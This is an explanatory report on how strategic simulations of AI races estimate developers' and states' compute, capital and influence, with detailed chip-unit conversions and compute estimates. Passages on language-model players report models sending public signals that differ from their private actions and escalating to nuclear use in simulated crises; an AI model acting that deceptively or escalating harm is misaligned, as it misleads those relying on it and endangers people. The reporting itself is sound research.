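# Measuring the compute, capital and influence of AI developers and governments for strategic simulation

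## Strategic simulations and the resources they track

A strategic simulation is a model or game in which several actors use their resources to pursue their aims over time. Military planners have long used such simulations to study competition and cooperation between states, and researchers now build them about artificial intelligence (AI). The players are usually the companies that train the most capable AI models, the governments of the United States and China, or both. Researchers usually use these simulations to study a race to some level of AI capability, including who gets there first, how much safety work the racers skip on the way, and whether an agreement to slow down could hold.

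Many of these simulations start each player with some amount of compute, capital and influence. Compute is the AI chips an actor can use, weighted by how powerful they are. Capital is the money an actor can spend or raise within the period the simulation covers. Influence is an actor's ability to change what governments, companies or the public decide. All three are hard to measure because developers rarely disclose how many chips they run, the money a company can raise next year depends on decisions investors have not yet made, and influence has no natural unit. Modellers therefore have to estimate the starting amounts, and a bad estimate can determine who wins before play begins.

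### Basic terms

An actor is a company or government that the simulation treats as a single decision-maker. OpenAI, for example, is one actor that includes its board, managers and engineers. An AI developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains leading general-purpose AI models, so Google DeepMind counts as a developer even though it belongs to Google.

A state variable is a quantity that the simulation records and updates during play, such as the number of chips Anthropic can use in a given year. Its starting value is its value when the simulation begins. For example, Anthropic's capital might start at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most starting values are based on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. A modeller might use the number of monthly users of a developer's chatbot as a proxy for the developer's influence.

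A stock is an amount held at one date, and a flow is an amount gained or spent over a period. The cash in a developer's accounts on December 31 is a stock, while its revenue for the year is a flow. It is easy to confuse the two, for instance by comparing one company's cash with a rival's annual sales. Flows also take time to become stocks. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national power in AI, a country's compute depends on accelerators (AI chips), water and electricity, and each has a different delay between the country noticing a shortage and new capacity arriving.

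### Equations, people and language models

Definitions of "simulation" vary. According to GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the US Department of Defense defines simulation as a method for implementing a model over time and distinguishes it from wargames, in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025), for example, describe *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which people play states and AI developers, as a strategic simulation game. In this wider sense, there are three kinds of strategic simulation, which differ in whether the decisions come from formulas, people or language models.

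In an equation model, formulas determine every choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The state variables are compute, capability and safety knowledge. Compute grows as K(t) = K₀e^(gt), with g set so that compute doubles every six months. Capability F rises at the rate φ(F)(xK)^ε, where x is the share of a company's compute used for capability research and φ(F) makes research more productive as models improve. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the rate. Safety knowledge S accumulates month by month and multiplies the hazard of catastrophe by e^(−S).

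Each company then picks the x that suits it best, given what its rivals do. Racing companies finish the period in 18 months, while a common rule on x would extend it to 69 months. Only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and fitted the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose the matching research share.

Gan sets the starting value of compute, K₀, to 1. This choice doesn't affect the finishing date if all companies start with the same compute, because K₀ cancels out of the formula. If they start with different amounts, the differences affect when each one finishes. Compute and research share enter the capability equation only as a product, so halving a company's starting compute delays it exactly as much as halving its research share. On Gan's numbers, it would finish after 22.1 months instead of 18. An equation model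 therefore needs measurements of real companies when its players are named companies rather than identical ones. Some equation models leave out resources altogether. RAND, a US research organisation, has published two-country examples by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

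Games played by people capture things that formulas miss, including subjective or irrational decisions. The Department of Defense credits wargames with key contributions to American planning for the Pacific in the Second World War. Most such games are too costly to repeat often, but a laboratory experiment can simplify the game enough to make repetition affordable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose each round between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Every Unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20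 percent chance of ending each round.

The researchers found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although they had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. People's measured taste for risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had previously done so and, to a lesser degree, if they had fallen behind in the race. These findings come from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their registered hypotheses had failed, so they need replication. If they hold up, they matter for assigning starting values, because a player who starts behind may behave differently as well as having less to spend.

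In the third kind, language models are the players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Such games are cheap to run and leave a written record of the reasoning behind every move. It is much less certain what we can learn from them about governments or companies. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has the more modest aim of reproducing known strategic mechanisms under controlled conditions, and does not claim that the models behave as human leaders or states do.

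*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of player on the Safe-or-Unsafe race. In an equation model of how strategies spread through a population, Unsafe play was 99.2 percent under low risk, 98.0 percent under medium risk and 1.9 percent under high risk. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average over the first five rounds. Seven language models ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). The comparison is rough, because the equations describe which strategies survive in a population and the other figures describe individual choices. Still, the rules were the same in each case, and the results differed widely by kind of player.

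A language model can also lose track of the state of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time but worked out the new state after a move only 22.2 percent of the time. The failure rate will not carry over to the leading models of 2026, which are far stronger than this small one. But with any model, it is sensible to have ordinary code track the state, as it did in their experiment.

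A player's aims can matter more than its resources. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war, but instructing that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot isolate the cause. They also warn that even a thousand runs of one model would share that model's biases, so the average would be precise but not accurate.

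### A running example: four developers and two states

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (David Ghiberdic and Zoe L, May 2026) presents a simulation of the third kind. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The simulation's code is open source and its design is simple, which makes it a convenient example of how compute, capital and influence work inside a game. It is a proof of concept, built in a project incubator, and its authors present it as one.

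The four competing AI developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. A language model from each company plays that company, so Claude plays Anthropic and GPT plays OpenAI. The United States and China hold the same three resources but have no player. Their resources change automatically and through scheduled events. Developers and states also have four "values", such as risk tolerance and transparency, on scales from 0 to 100.

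One turn is one year. All four developers propose their moves without seeing the others', and each may take up to two of seven actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acquire compute | Buys chip capacity from the national pool |
| Accelerate infrastructure | Raises the amount of compute the home state adds each turn |
| Invest capital | Returns 10 percent in the next turn |
| Build influence | Raises the developer's own influence |
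| Publish a narrative | Moves one value of any actor by up to 5 points |
| Diminish a competitor | Lowers a rival's influence |
| Lobby an institution | Nudges the home state's values toward the developer's own |

Capital and influence are scored from 0 to 100. Compute is measured in H200 equivalents (the H200 is an Nvidia AI chip) and capped in two ways. The two states together can hold at most 5,000, and only part of each state's total may go to AI, half in the United States and four fifths in China. For example, if the United States held 2,000, its three developers could hold 1,000 between them. When their requests exceed what is left, the program scales the requests down in proportion. The 5,000 cap makes sense only as a game quantity, since individual real data centers hold many times that number of chips.

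Besides returns on investment, a developer in the simulation earns capital from "market demand", modelled as influence times compute. Suppose one developer has a compute of 40 and an influence of 60, and a rival has 20 and 30. Before any rescaling, the first earns 2,400 and the second 600. A twofold lead in each resource therefore becomes a fourfold lead in income, which the leader can spend on more compute. Errors multiply too. If a modeller sets both starting values 20 percent too high, first-year income will be 44 percent too high.

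The resource score is a weighted sum:

formula score = 0.34 × normalised compute + 0.33 × capital + 0.33 × influence

Normalised compute is compute converted to the same scale as capital and influence. A developer with 60, 40 and 50 points in the three resources has an overall score of 50.1. The weights are nearly equal, so a point of influence counts about as much as a point of compute, regardless of what it took to acquire each.

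A jury of three language models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) gives each developer a separate alignment score, also from 0 to 100, for how it behaved during the turn. The overall score combines the two scores with weights that the user can change. If a developer's final overall score is at least twice the runner-up's, the simulation records a "dominant win", which is interpreted as a sign of either exceptional alignment or a dangerous concentration of power.

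Ghiberdic and Zoe L ran the simulation dozens of times, for three simulated years each, under scenarios that included a partial nationalisation of American compute, new tariffs on AI hardware and a breakthrough in alignment research. They never saw a dominant win, but resources could still have been unevenly spread, because alignment scores can narrow the gap between developers' overall scores. For example, two developers with formula scores of 70 and 30 are far enough apart for a dominant win on resources alone. If both also receive an alignment score of 70, and the formula and alignment scores count equally, their overall scores are 70 and 50, which are too close for a dominant win.

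Claude improved the most over its starting position, but there are at least two reasons to be careful with that result. An actor that starts near the top of a 0-to-100 scale has little room to rise, so the ranking depends partly on the starting values. Claude, GPT and Gemini are also on the jury that awards the alignment scores, while DeepSeek has no model there. DeepSeek kept raising its transparency and democratic tendency, contrary to the values the authors had assigned to it. They do not know why, but suggest that the design may encourage good behaviour, or that China gains if the United States slows down to work on alignment.

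Runs in which the developers could message each other scored higher on a jury's measure of general prosperity. The nationalisation scenario pushed players toward hoarding resources, while the alignment breakthrough scenario pushed them toward openness. The weights in the overall score also had a strong effect. Players bought compute and invested when resources counted for more, and the scoring rewarded honest messages and restraint when alignment counted for more.

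The paper describes its analysis as preliminary and says that firm conclusions would need more and longer runs, as well as statistical tests. It also says that the short list of actions limits which strategies can appear. The simulation doesn't model chip depreciation and has no action for making international agreements. The paper also calls for better starting values than the current ones, which came from earlier research, user counts and conversations with language models.

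### Four meanings of "having" a resource

In the simulation, a developer and its home state both have compute. For real companies and governments, having compute can mean several different things. An actor may own chips or use them, often by renting them from others. A state may also host chips on its territory, or be able to seize them or direct their use through emergency powers or nationalisation.

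Imagine a data center in Ohio with 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, a unit that expresses any AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. An American cloud company owns all of it. An AI developer rents 70,000, and other customers rent the rest. Now move the same building to Norway:

| Meaning | Data center in Ohio | Same data center in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | The cloud company | The cloud company |
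| Using | The developer (70,000) and other customers (30,000) | The same |
| Hosting | The United States | Norway |
| Seizing or directing | The US government | Norway, which can take the building; perhaps the US government, through orders to the American owner |

Each entry is a defensible answer to the question of who has the chips, but a modeller who combines entries from different rows can count the same chips twice. Suppose the data center is in Ohio and a simulation has two actors, the developer and the United States. If the modeller enters 70,000 H100-equivalents for the developer's rented capacity and 100,000 for the compute on American soil, the simulation will contain 170,000, although only 100,000 exist. If the rules let both actors use all the compute assigned to them, the developer could train a model and the government could run a military program on the same 70,000 chips in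 the same month. Adding the cloud company as a third actor would bring the total to 270,000.

National figures can lead to this mistake because they usually count what is located in a country. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of the United States and China, cites 5,381 data centers in the United States and about 449 in China, a ratio of about twelve to one. The count is a weak proxy for compute because it gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant AI campus. It also doesn't show how many of the US data centers serve the government, how many serve AI developers, and how many run software unrelated to AI.

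Ghiberdic and Zoe L avoid part of the problem by applying the 5,000 limit only to the states' compute. The developers draw on the national pools, so their chips are not counted twice toward the limit. The nationalisation scenario is harder to handle. If the American total already includes every chip in the country, seizing some of them gives the government much more control but leaves the total unchanged. If the program does add the seized chips to the state's holding, it must subtract them from the developers' holdings in the same turn to avoid counting them twice.

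The same confusion can arise with money. An investor's promise of $10 billion to a developer may count toward the capital of both, and a state that can tax or freeze a company's funds can, in a sense, claim them too.

A modeller can avoid double-counting by listing each block of chips once, with separate columns for its owner, its user, its host country and the government that can direct it. Each rule of the game then uses one column. Research progress depends on who uses the chips, a loan secured on hardware depends on who owns them, and a power shortage affects whoever runs chips in the host country. A nationalisation may change the user, the owner or both without changing the number of chips.

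## Choosing a unit of compute

After listing each block of chips, a modeller decides how to express its size. Six units are in common use. Two of them concern inference (running a trained model), and one of those two concerns AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Physical chips | The power of each chip | How many chips can a government seize, inspect or license for export? |
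| H100-equivalents | Peak arithmetic speed | Memory, links between chips, software | How much training and research could each actor do? |
| Megawatts of IT power | Electricity the computing equipment can draw | Computing done per watt | Will a power shortage hold an actor back? |
| Memory bandwidth | How fast chips can read stored data | Arithmetic speed, links between chips | How quickly can an actor's chips generate text? |
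| Agent-serving capacity | AI agents the chips can run at once | Training, and agents unlike those assumed | How many customers or automated researchers can an actor supply? |
| Operations in a training run | Total arithmetic spent on one model | Everything else the chips do | Who first completes a run of a given size, or crosses a legal limit? |

The operations in a training run add up over weeks or months, so they are a flow. The other units describe a stock.

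### H100-equivalents

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing another chip's peak 8-bit speed by that figure gives its H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents per chip = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates developers' compute, defines a chip's H100-equivalents as its peak operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip peaks at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's GB200 peaks at about 5,000 trillion, so it counts as about 2.53. A developer with 100,000 Trainium2 chips therefore has about 66,000 H100-equivalents, while one with 100,000 GB200s has about 253,000.

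A plain chip count would rank those two developers equally. It also understates growth when manufacturers move to more powerful chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute in those shipments doubled, with roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter providing 2 million H100-equivalents.

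The H100-equivalent also has a weakness, because it measures only a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as 1. The simulation by Ghiberdic and Zoe L, which measures compute in H200 equivalents, could therefore switch to H100-equivalents without changing a number. But the H200 has about 40 percent more memory bandwidth and much more memory than the H100. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that Nvidia reports the H200 runs language models up to twice as fast. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits on China, peaks at 296 trillion operations per second and counts as only 0.15, but IFP rates it as highly competitive for some inference work at its price.

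### Megawatts

Companies often disclose the power capacity of their data centers and not the number of chips inside. To convert, a modeller needs the power each chip takes up, including its share of the server and network equipment. Epoch AI estimates 871 watts for a Trainium2. One megawatt therefore runs about 1,148 of them, and multiplying by 0.656 gives roughly 754 H100-equivalents. For a mixed fleet of Nvidia and Google chips, Epoch AI uses 977 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At 100 MW:

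- Trainium2: 100 × 754 = 75,400 H100-equivalents
- Mixed Nvidia and Google fleet: 100 × 977 = 97,700 H100-equivalents

The mixed fleet gets 30 percent more compute from the same electricity. The age of the chips can matter more than the maker. Based on Epoch AI's figures for individual Nvidia chips, 100 MW would run about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the compute of about 121,000 H100s.

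These conversion rates are estimates. Epoch AI lets the Trainium2 rate vary between 0.85 and 1.2 times its central value, and the mixed rate between 0.8 and 1.25 times. That gives 64,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents for the Trainium2 site and 78,000 to 122,000 for the mixed one. The mixed site probably has more compute, but the ranges overlap.

A larger error comes from confusing IT power with facility power, which also covers cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI assumes that a facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power. If a company's "100 MW" refers to the facility, only 59 to 91 MW reaches the computing equipment, and the estimate for the mixed fleet falls to between 57,000 and 89,000 H100-equivalents.

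Measuring compute in megawatts also understates its growth, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled during 2025, while Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's compute grew about four and a half times. A simulation that derives compute from electricity supply therefore needs a separate term for chip efficiency, or its compute will grow too slowly.

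### Operations in a training run

The size of a training run, in operations, is the product of four numbers: the number of H100-equivalents, the H100's peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

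Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their peak. They perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and would need 73 days for a run of that size. If the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, as most developers still did in 2025 according to IFP, the chips run about half as fast and the same run takes 146 days. Two actors with equal stocks can therefore finish the same run months apart because they use different number formats, a difference that a count of H100-equivalents does not include.

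### 8-bit or 4-bit: an advantage of 21 or 49 times

Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but this increases rounding error. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, need at least 8 bits per number. A GB300 peaks at 5,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers.

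In December 2025, IFP forecast that chips produced in 2026 would add 21 times as much AI compute in the United States as in China if measured at 8 bits, and 49 times as much at 4 bits, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. Both figures cover the same chips, expressed as a number of B300s (another Blackwell chip) running at 8 bits. If developers can make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, each B300 counts as three, while a Huawei chip counts for no more than before. The American advantage grows by a factor of 2.3 rather than 3, presumably because the American total includes chips that gain less from 4-bit arithmetic.

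An earlier IFP report got 31 times using a third unit, total processing performance, which US export rules use. This unit multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so each 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. By this measure, a GB300 is worth (4 × 15,000) ÷ (8 × 1,979), or 3.8 H100s. Counting operations alone, a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s at 8 bits and 7.6 at 4 bits, which is why 31 falls between 21 and 49.

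The right figure depends on how developers use their chips. IFP preferred 8-bit performance because industry experts told it that no company was yet using 4-bit arithmetic for training at scale. For inference, a Hopper chip can store a model in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which captures part of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic. The newsletter ChinaTalk later wrote in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that developers are training newer models at 4 bits, which would move the figure toward 49. The assumption of no exports is also out of date, because news came shortly after IFP published that the US government would allow H200 sales to China.

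The formats are easy to mix up. ChinaTalk lists the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is about twice IFP's 8-bit figure for Blackwell chips and matches IFP's 4-bit figure for the GB200. A modeller who used ChinaTalk's figure would roughly double the estimated compute of every Blackwell fleet.

### Capacity for running AI agents

A chip handles a request to a language model in two steps. It first processes the input, which mostly takes arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it reads the model's parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this second step, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

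Agents add to the load on memory. As an agent works, its instructions, files and earlier steps pile up, and the chips cache a processed copy to avoid repeating the work. These caches take up memory, which limits how many agents can run at once. Large models must also be spread over several chips, which then exchange data for every token. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory that agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's design. A fixed exchange rate between chips therefore can't be right for every agent.

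Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is an attempt to set a useful rate anyway. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the group built it because inference can improve much more from one chip to the next than arithmetic speed suggests. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time, based on arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and support for low-precision numbers, such as 4-bit. The assumed workload is a model with 262,000 tokens already in its cache that processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. These details come from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The total power of AI chips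 grew 4.6-fold in a year").

On this index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, compared with 2.5 by peak 8-bit speed. The choice of unit also changes estimates for the whole industry. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold. By the end of that period, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak performance but about 73 percent of its agent-serving capacity.

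The 90% interval for the growth in serving capacity, 4.2 to 5.1 times, covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type manufacturers shipped. It does not cover errors in the index, which leaves out software maturity and the quirks of particular models. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the GB300's real throughput was about half the modelled figure. The same proportional shortfall on every chip would not affect comparisons between actors, but if some chips fall short by more than others, for instance because their software is less developed, the index will overstate their owners' capacity relative to other actors'.

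Epoch AI's assumed workload is also at the demanding end. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis built a test from real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444. Most of the input comes from the cache, as Epoch AI assumes, but the total input is only about half what Epoch AI assumes. Another test, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures the most agents a system can run per megawatt it draws while meeting set response times. Nvidia says this test's requests average only about 27,000 tokens, and reports that a GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s.

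"Up to" figures from a chip's maker are best cases and make poor starting values. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's measurement that its next system, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent work. Epoch AI's index puts the gain at about 2.2 times per chip. Both figures could be right, since they use different units, but a modeller who used the first would project a very different capacity for 2027 than one who used the second.

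The choice of unit can even reverse who is ahead. Suppose developer A uses 100,000 GB300s and developer B uses 250,000 H200s. With Epoch AI's power estimates and index, and IFP's figures for speed and bandwidth, they compare as follows:

| Unit | Developer A | Developer B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 250,000 | B, 2.5 to 1 |
| IT power | 222 MW | 363 MW | B, 1.6 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | B, 1.5 to 1 |
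| Peak 8-bit speed (H100-equivalents) | 253,000 | 250,000 | Level |
| Peak speed at each chip's lowest precision (H100-equivalents) | 758,000 | 250,000 | A, 3 to 1 |
| Agent-serving capacity (in H200s) | 800,000 | 250,000 | A, 3.2 to 1 |

B can serve fewer agents despite having more total memory bandwidth, because agents also need other resources. A simulation with a single number for compute has to use one of these rows. If its rules cover both training and selling AI services, two numbers per actor would be safer.

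### Can many weaker chips replace fewer strong ones?

Adding up H100-equivalents assumes that a larger number of weaker chips can do the work of fewer, stronger ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has defended that assumption for China. In a podcast interview that ChinaTalk quotes, he called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China could not simply put four or ten times as many chips together.

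IFP argues more narrowly that H200s can replace B300s at a higher cost. An eight-chip B300 server peaks at 36,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an eight-chip H200 server at 16,000 trillion, so it takes 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server. At the rental prices IFP uses, those H200 servers cost 23 percent more. They also need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and 52 percent more power. IFP assumes that servers account for 71 percent of a training cluster's cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent. With those weights, the H200 cluster costs about 45 percent more, close to IFP's rounded figure of 50 percent. A determined state can pay that. But the result depends on 8-bit training. If the B300s could train at their full 4-bit speed, the H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much as the B300 cluster.

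IFP estimated that inference on H200s costs one to five times as much as on Blackwells. Nvidia had advertised the GB200 as 30 times better than the H200. IFP divided that figure by 2 because developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 because the comparison assumed poorly networked H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That left an advantage of 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the most doubtful, since it relies on a way of linking H200s that Nvidia no longer appears to sell.

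ChinaTalk argues that weaker chips stop being a substitute for better ones long before the totals match. Its example has two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, tightly connected in a few data centers. The other has about 7 million chips, including only 50,000 of the best, which are scattered. The second country's chips lack 4-bit arithmetic, so it gains nothing when developers move to lower precision. They also have less memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell. Because each chip does less, the chips must exchange data over the network more often. Even in an eight-chip B200 server, the chips read from their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes per second but exchange data at only 14.4. Chips wait during every exchange, so adding more chips eventually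 brings no further gain.

ChinaTalk adds that slow links can stop a model from learning properly. This is a weaker point, because developers normally have all the chips wait for each update to finish, which makes training slower and more expensive but does not corrupt the result.

The two sides are partly discussing different chips. IFP compares neighbouring generations from one manufacturer, while most of the second country's chips in ChinaTalk's example are far weaker than an H200. IFP also says that Huawei's chips are less reliable than their specifications suggest, especially in large clusters. Huang and IFP each have a stake in the answer. Huang sells chips and benefits if export controls look pointless, and IFP's case against selling H200s to China is stronger if they are nearly as useful as Blackwells.

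Measurements on real models suggest that the number of H200s needed to replace a newer chip depends heavily on the workload. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* reports that a B300 produced 2,181 tokens per second and an H200 produced 867 on a trillion-parameter model that gave each user 40 tokens per second. Two and a half H200s could therefore replace one B300, almost exactly as their H100-equivalents imply, but each token would cost about a third more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* reports a much larger gap for coding-agent sessions on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that gave each user 107 tokens per second. A GB300 produced 11,814 tokens per second and an H200 only 70, a ratio of 169, and the H200's tokens cost about 90 times as much. That is far outside IFP's range of one to five.

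Memory is a likely reason for the gap. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, and an eight-chip H200 server has only about 1.1 terabytes. The model therefore has to run across several servers, which have slower links between them, while a GB300 system connects 72 chips directly. The model, the speed and the type of task all differ between the two tests, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each difference matters.

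This is a reason not to apply a single discount to weak chips in a simulation. Pooling all of an actor's H100-equivalents is reasonable for work that splits into independent pieces, such as small experiments or serving modest models. For the largest training runs and for fast agents on the largest models, the rules could count only strong chips in well-connected clusters, or add a cost for using the rest. That cost might start at IFP's 50 percent for training on H200s and should be much higher for chips with less memory and slower links.

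## Estimating how much compute each AI developer uses

AI developers rarely publish how many chips they use. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts of electricity rather than in chips. Researchers estimate the other companies' capacity from cloud bills, securities filings, satellite images of data centers and, for Anthropic, a guess made by a rival company.

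Epoch AI has used such evidence to estimate how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's main AI division) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). The estimates cover the chips a developer can use for research, training or inference, whoever owns them, including rented chips that are idle. Each developer's estimate leaves out chips that its parent company rents to outsiders, so a Google chip that Anthropic rents counts for Anthropic and not for Google DeepMind.

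### Four routes to an estimate

| Route | Calculation | Developers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | Megawatts of IT power × H100-equivalents per megawatt | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Cloud spending | Yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760 hours) | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Parent company's chips | Chips the parent owns × share already running × developer's share | Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs |
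| Known data centers | Chips running at each site, added up in H100-equivalents | SpaceXAI |

The best way to estimate a developer's compute depends on how it gets its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware, so they have large cloud bills. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but don't publish how many their AI divisions can use. SpaceXAI runs most of its chips at two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, where outsiders can count them. Adding up known sites gives only a minimum for a developer that rents capacity in many places.

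### OpenAI: from 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI reported that its capacity grew from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into an estimate of compute, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses the median result as the central estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the 90% interval.

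The calculation starts from 1,900 MW and makes three adjustments:

1. **Rounding.** OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower.
2. **Power definition.** There is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10 percent chance that it meant facility power. In the second case, the figure has to be divided by 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power.
3. **Accuracy.** OpenAI's own total might be slightly wrong. The range for this is 0.9 to 1.2 times the stated figure, with a median of 1.04.

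These adjustments nearly cancel out. The median IT power is 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

The next step is to work out which chips draw that power. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips in 2025 and mostly rents them on contracts lasting several years, so old chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that use 1,500 watts each and a million A100s (an older chip) that use 1,000 watts each, the H100s would account for 60 percent of the power. Epoch AI would then assume that 100 MW of new capacity contained 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.

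An H100 takes up about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090 watts. Dividing each block of power by the watts per chip gives the number of chips, and converting those to H100-equivalents gives a total of 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), or roughly 890 per megawatt. The installation delay affects this estimate because Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. If chips took longer to install, fewer of those running at the end of 2025 were Blackwells, and the same electricity supported less computing.

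Choosing the definition of power is the weakest step. Epoch AI favours IT power partly because technology companies usually quote it, and partly because the other definition gives just over 1 million H100-equivalents, which seems too low. The second reason relies on an expectation of what the answer should be, so it needs support from a separate source.

OpenAI's cloud bills provide some. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are flows over whole years, while the aim is to find the stock of chips on December 31. Epoch AI therefore estimates the run rate at the end of the year, meaning the current pace of spending scaled up to twelve months, and divides it by rental prices. In a simplified version of the calculation, a smooth growth curve through the two annual totals reaches about $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $1.70 per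 H100-equivalent-hour, the price that reproduces Epoch AI's median, this gives:

$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760) ≈ 1.64 million H100-equivalents

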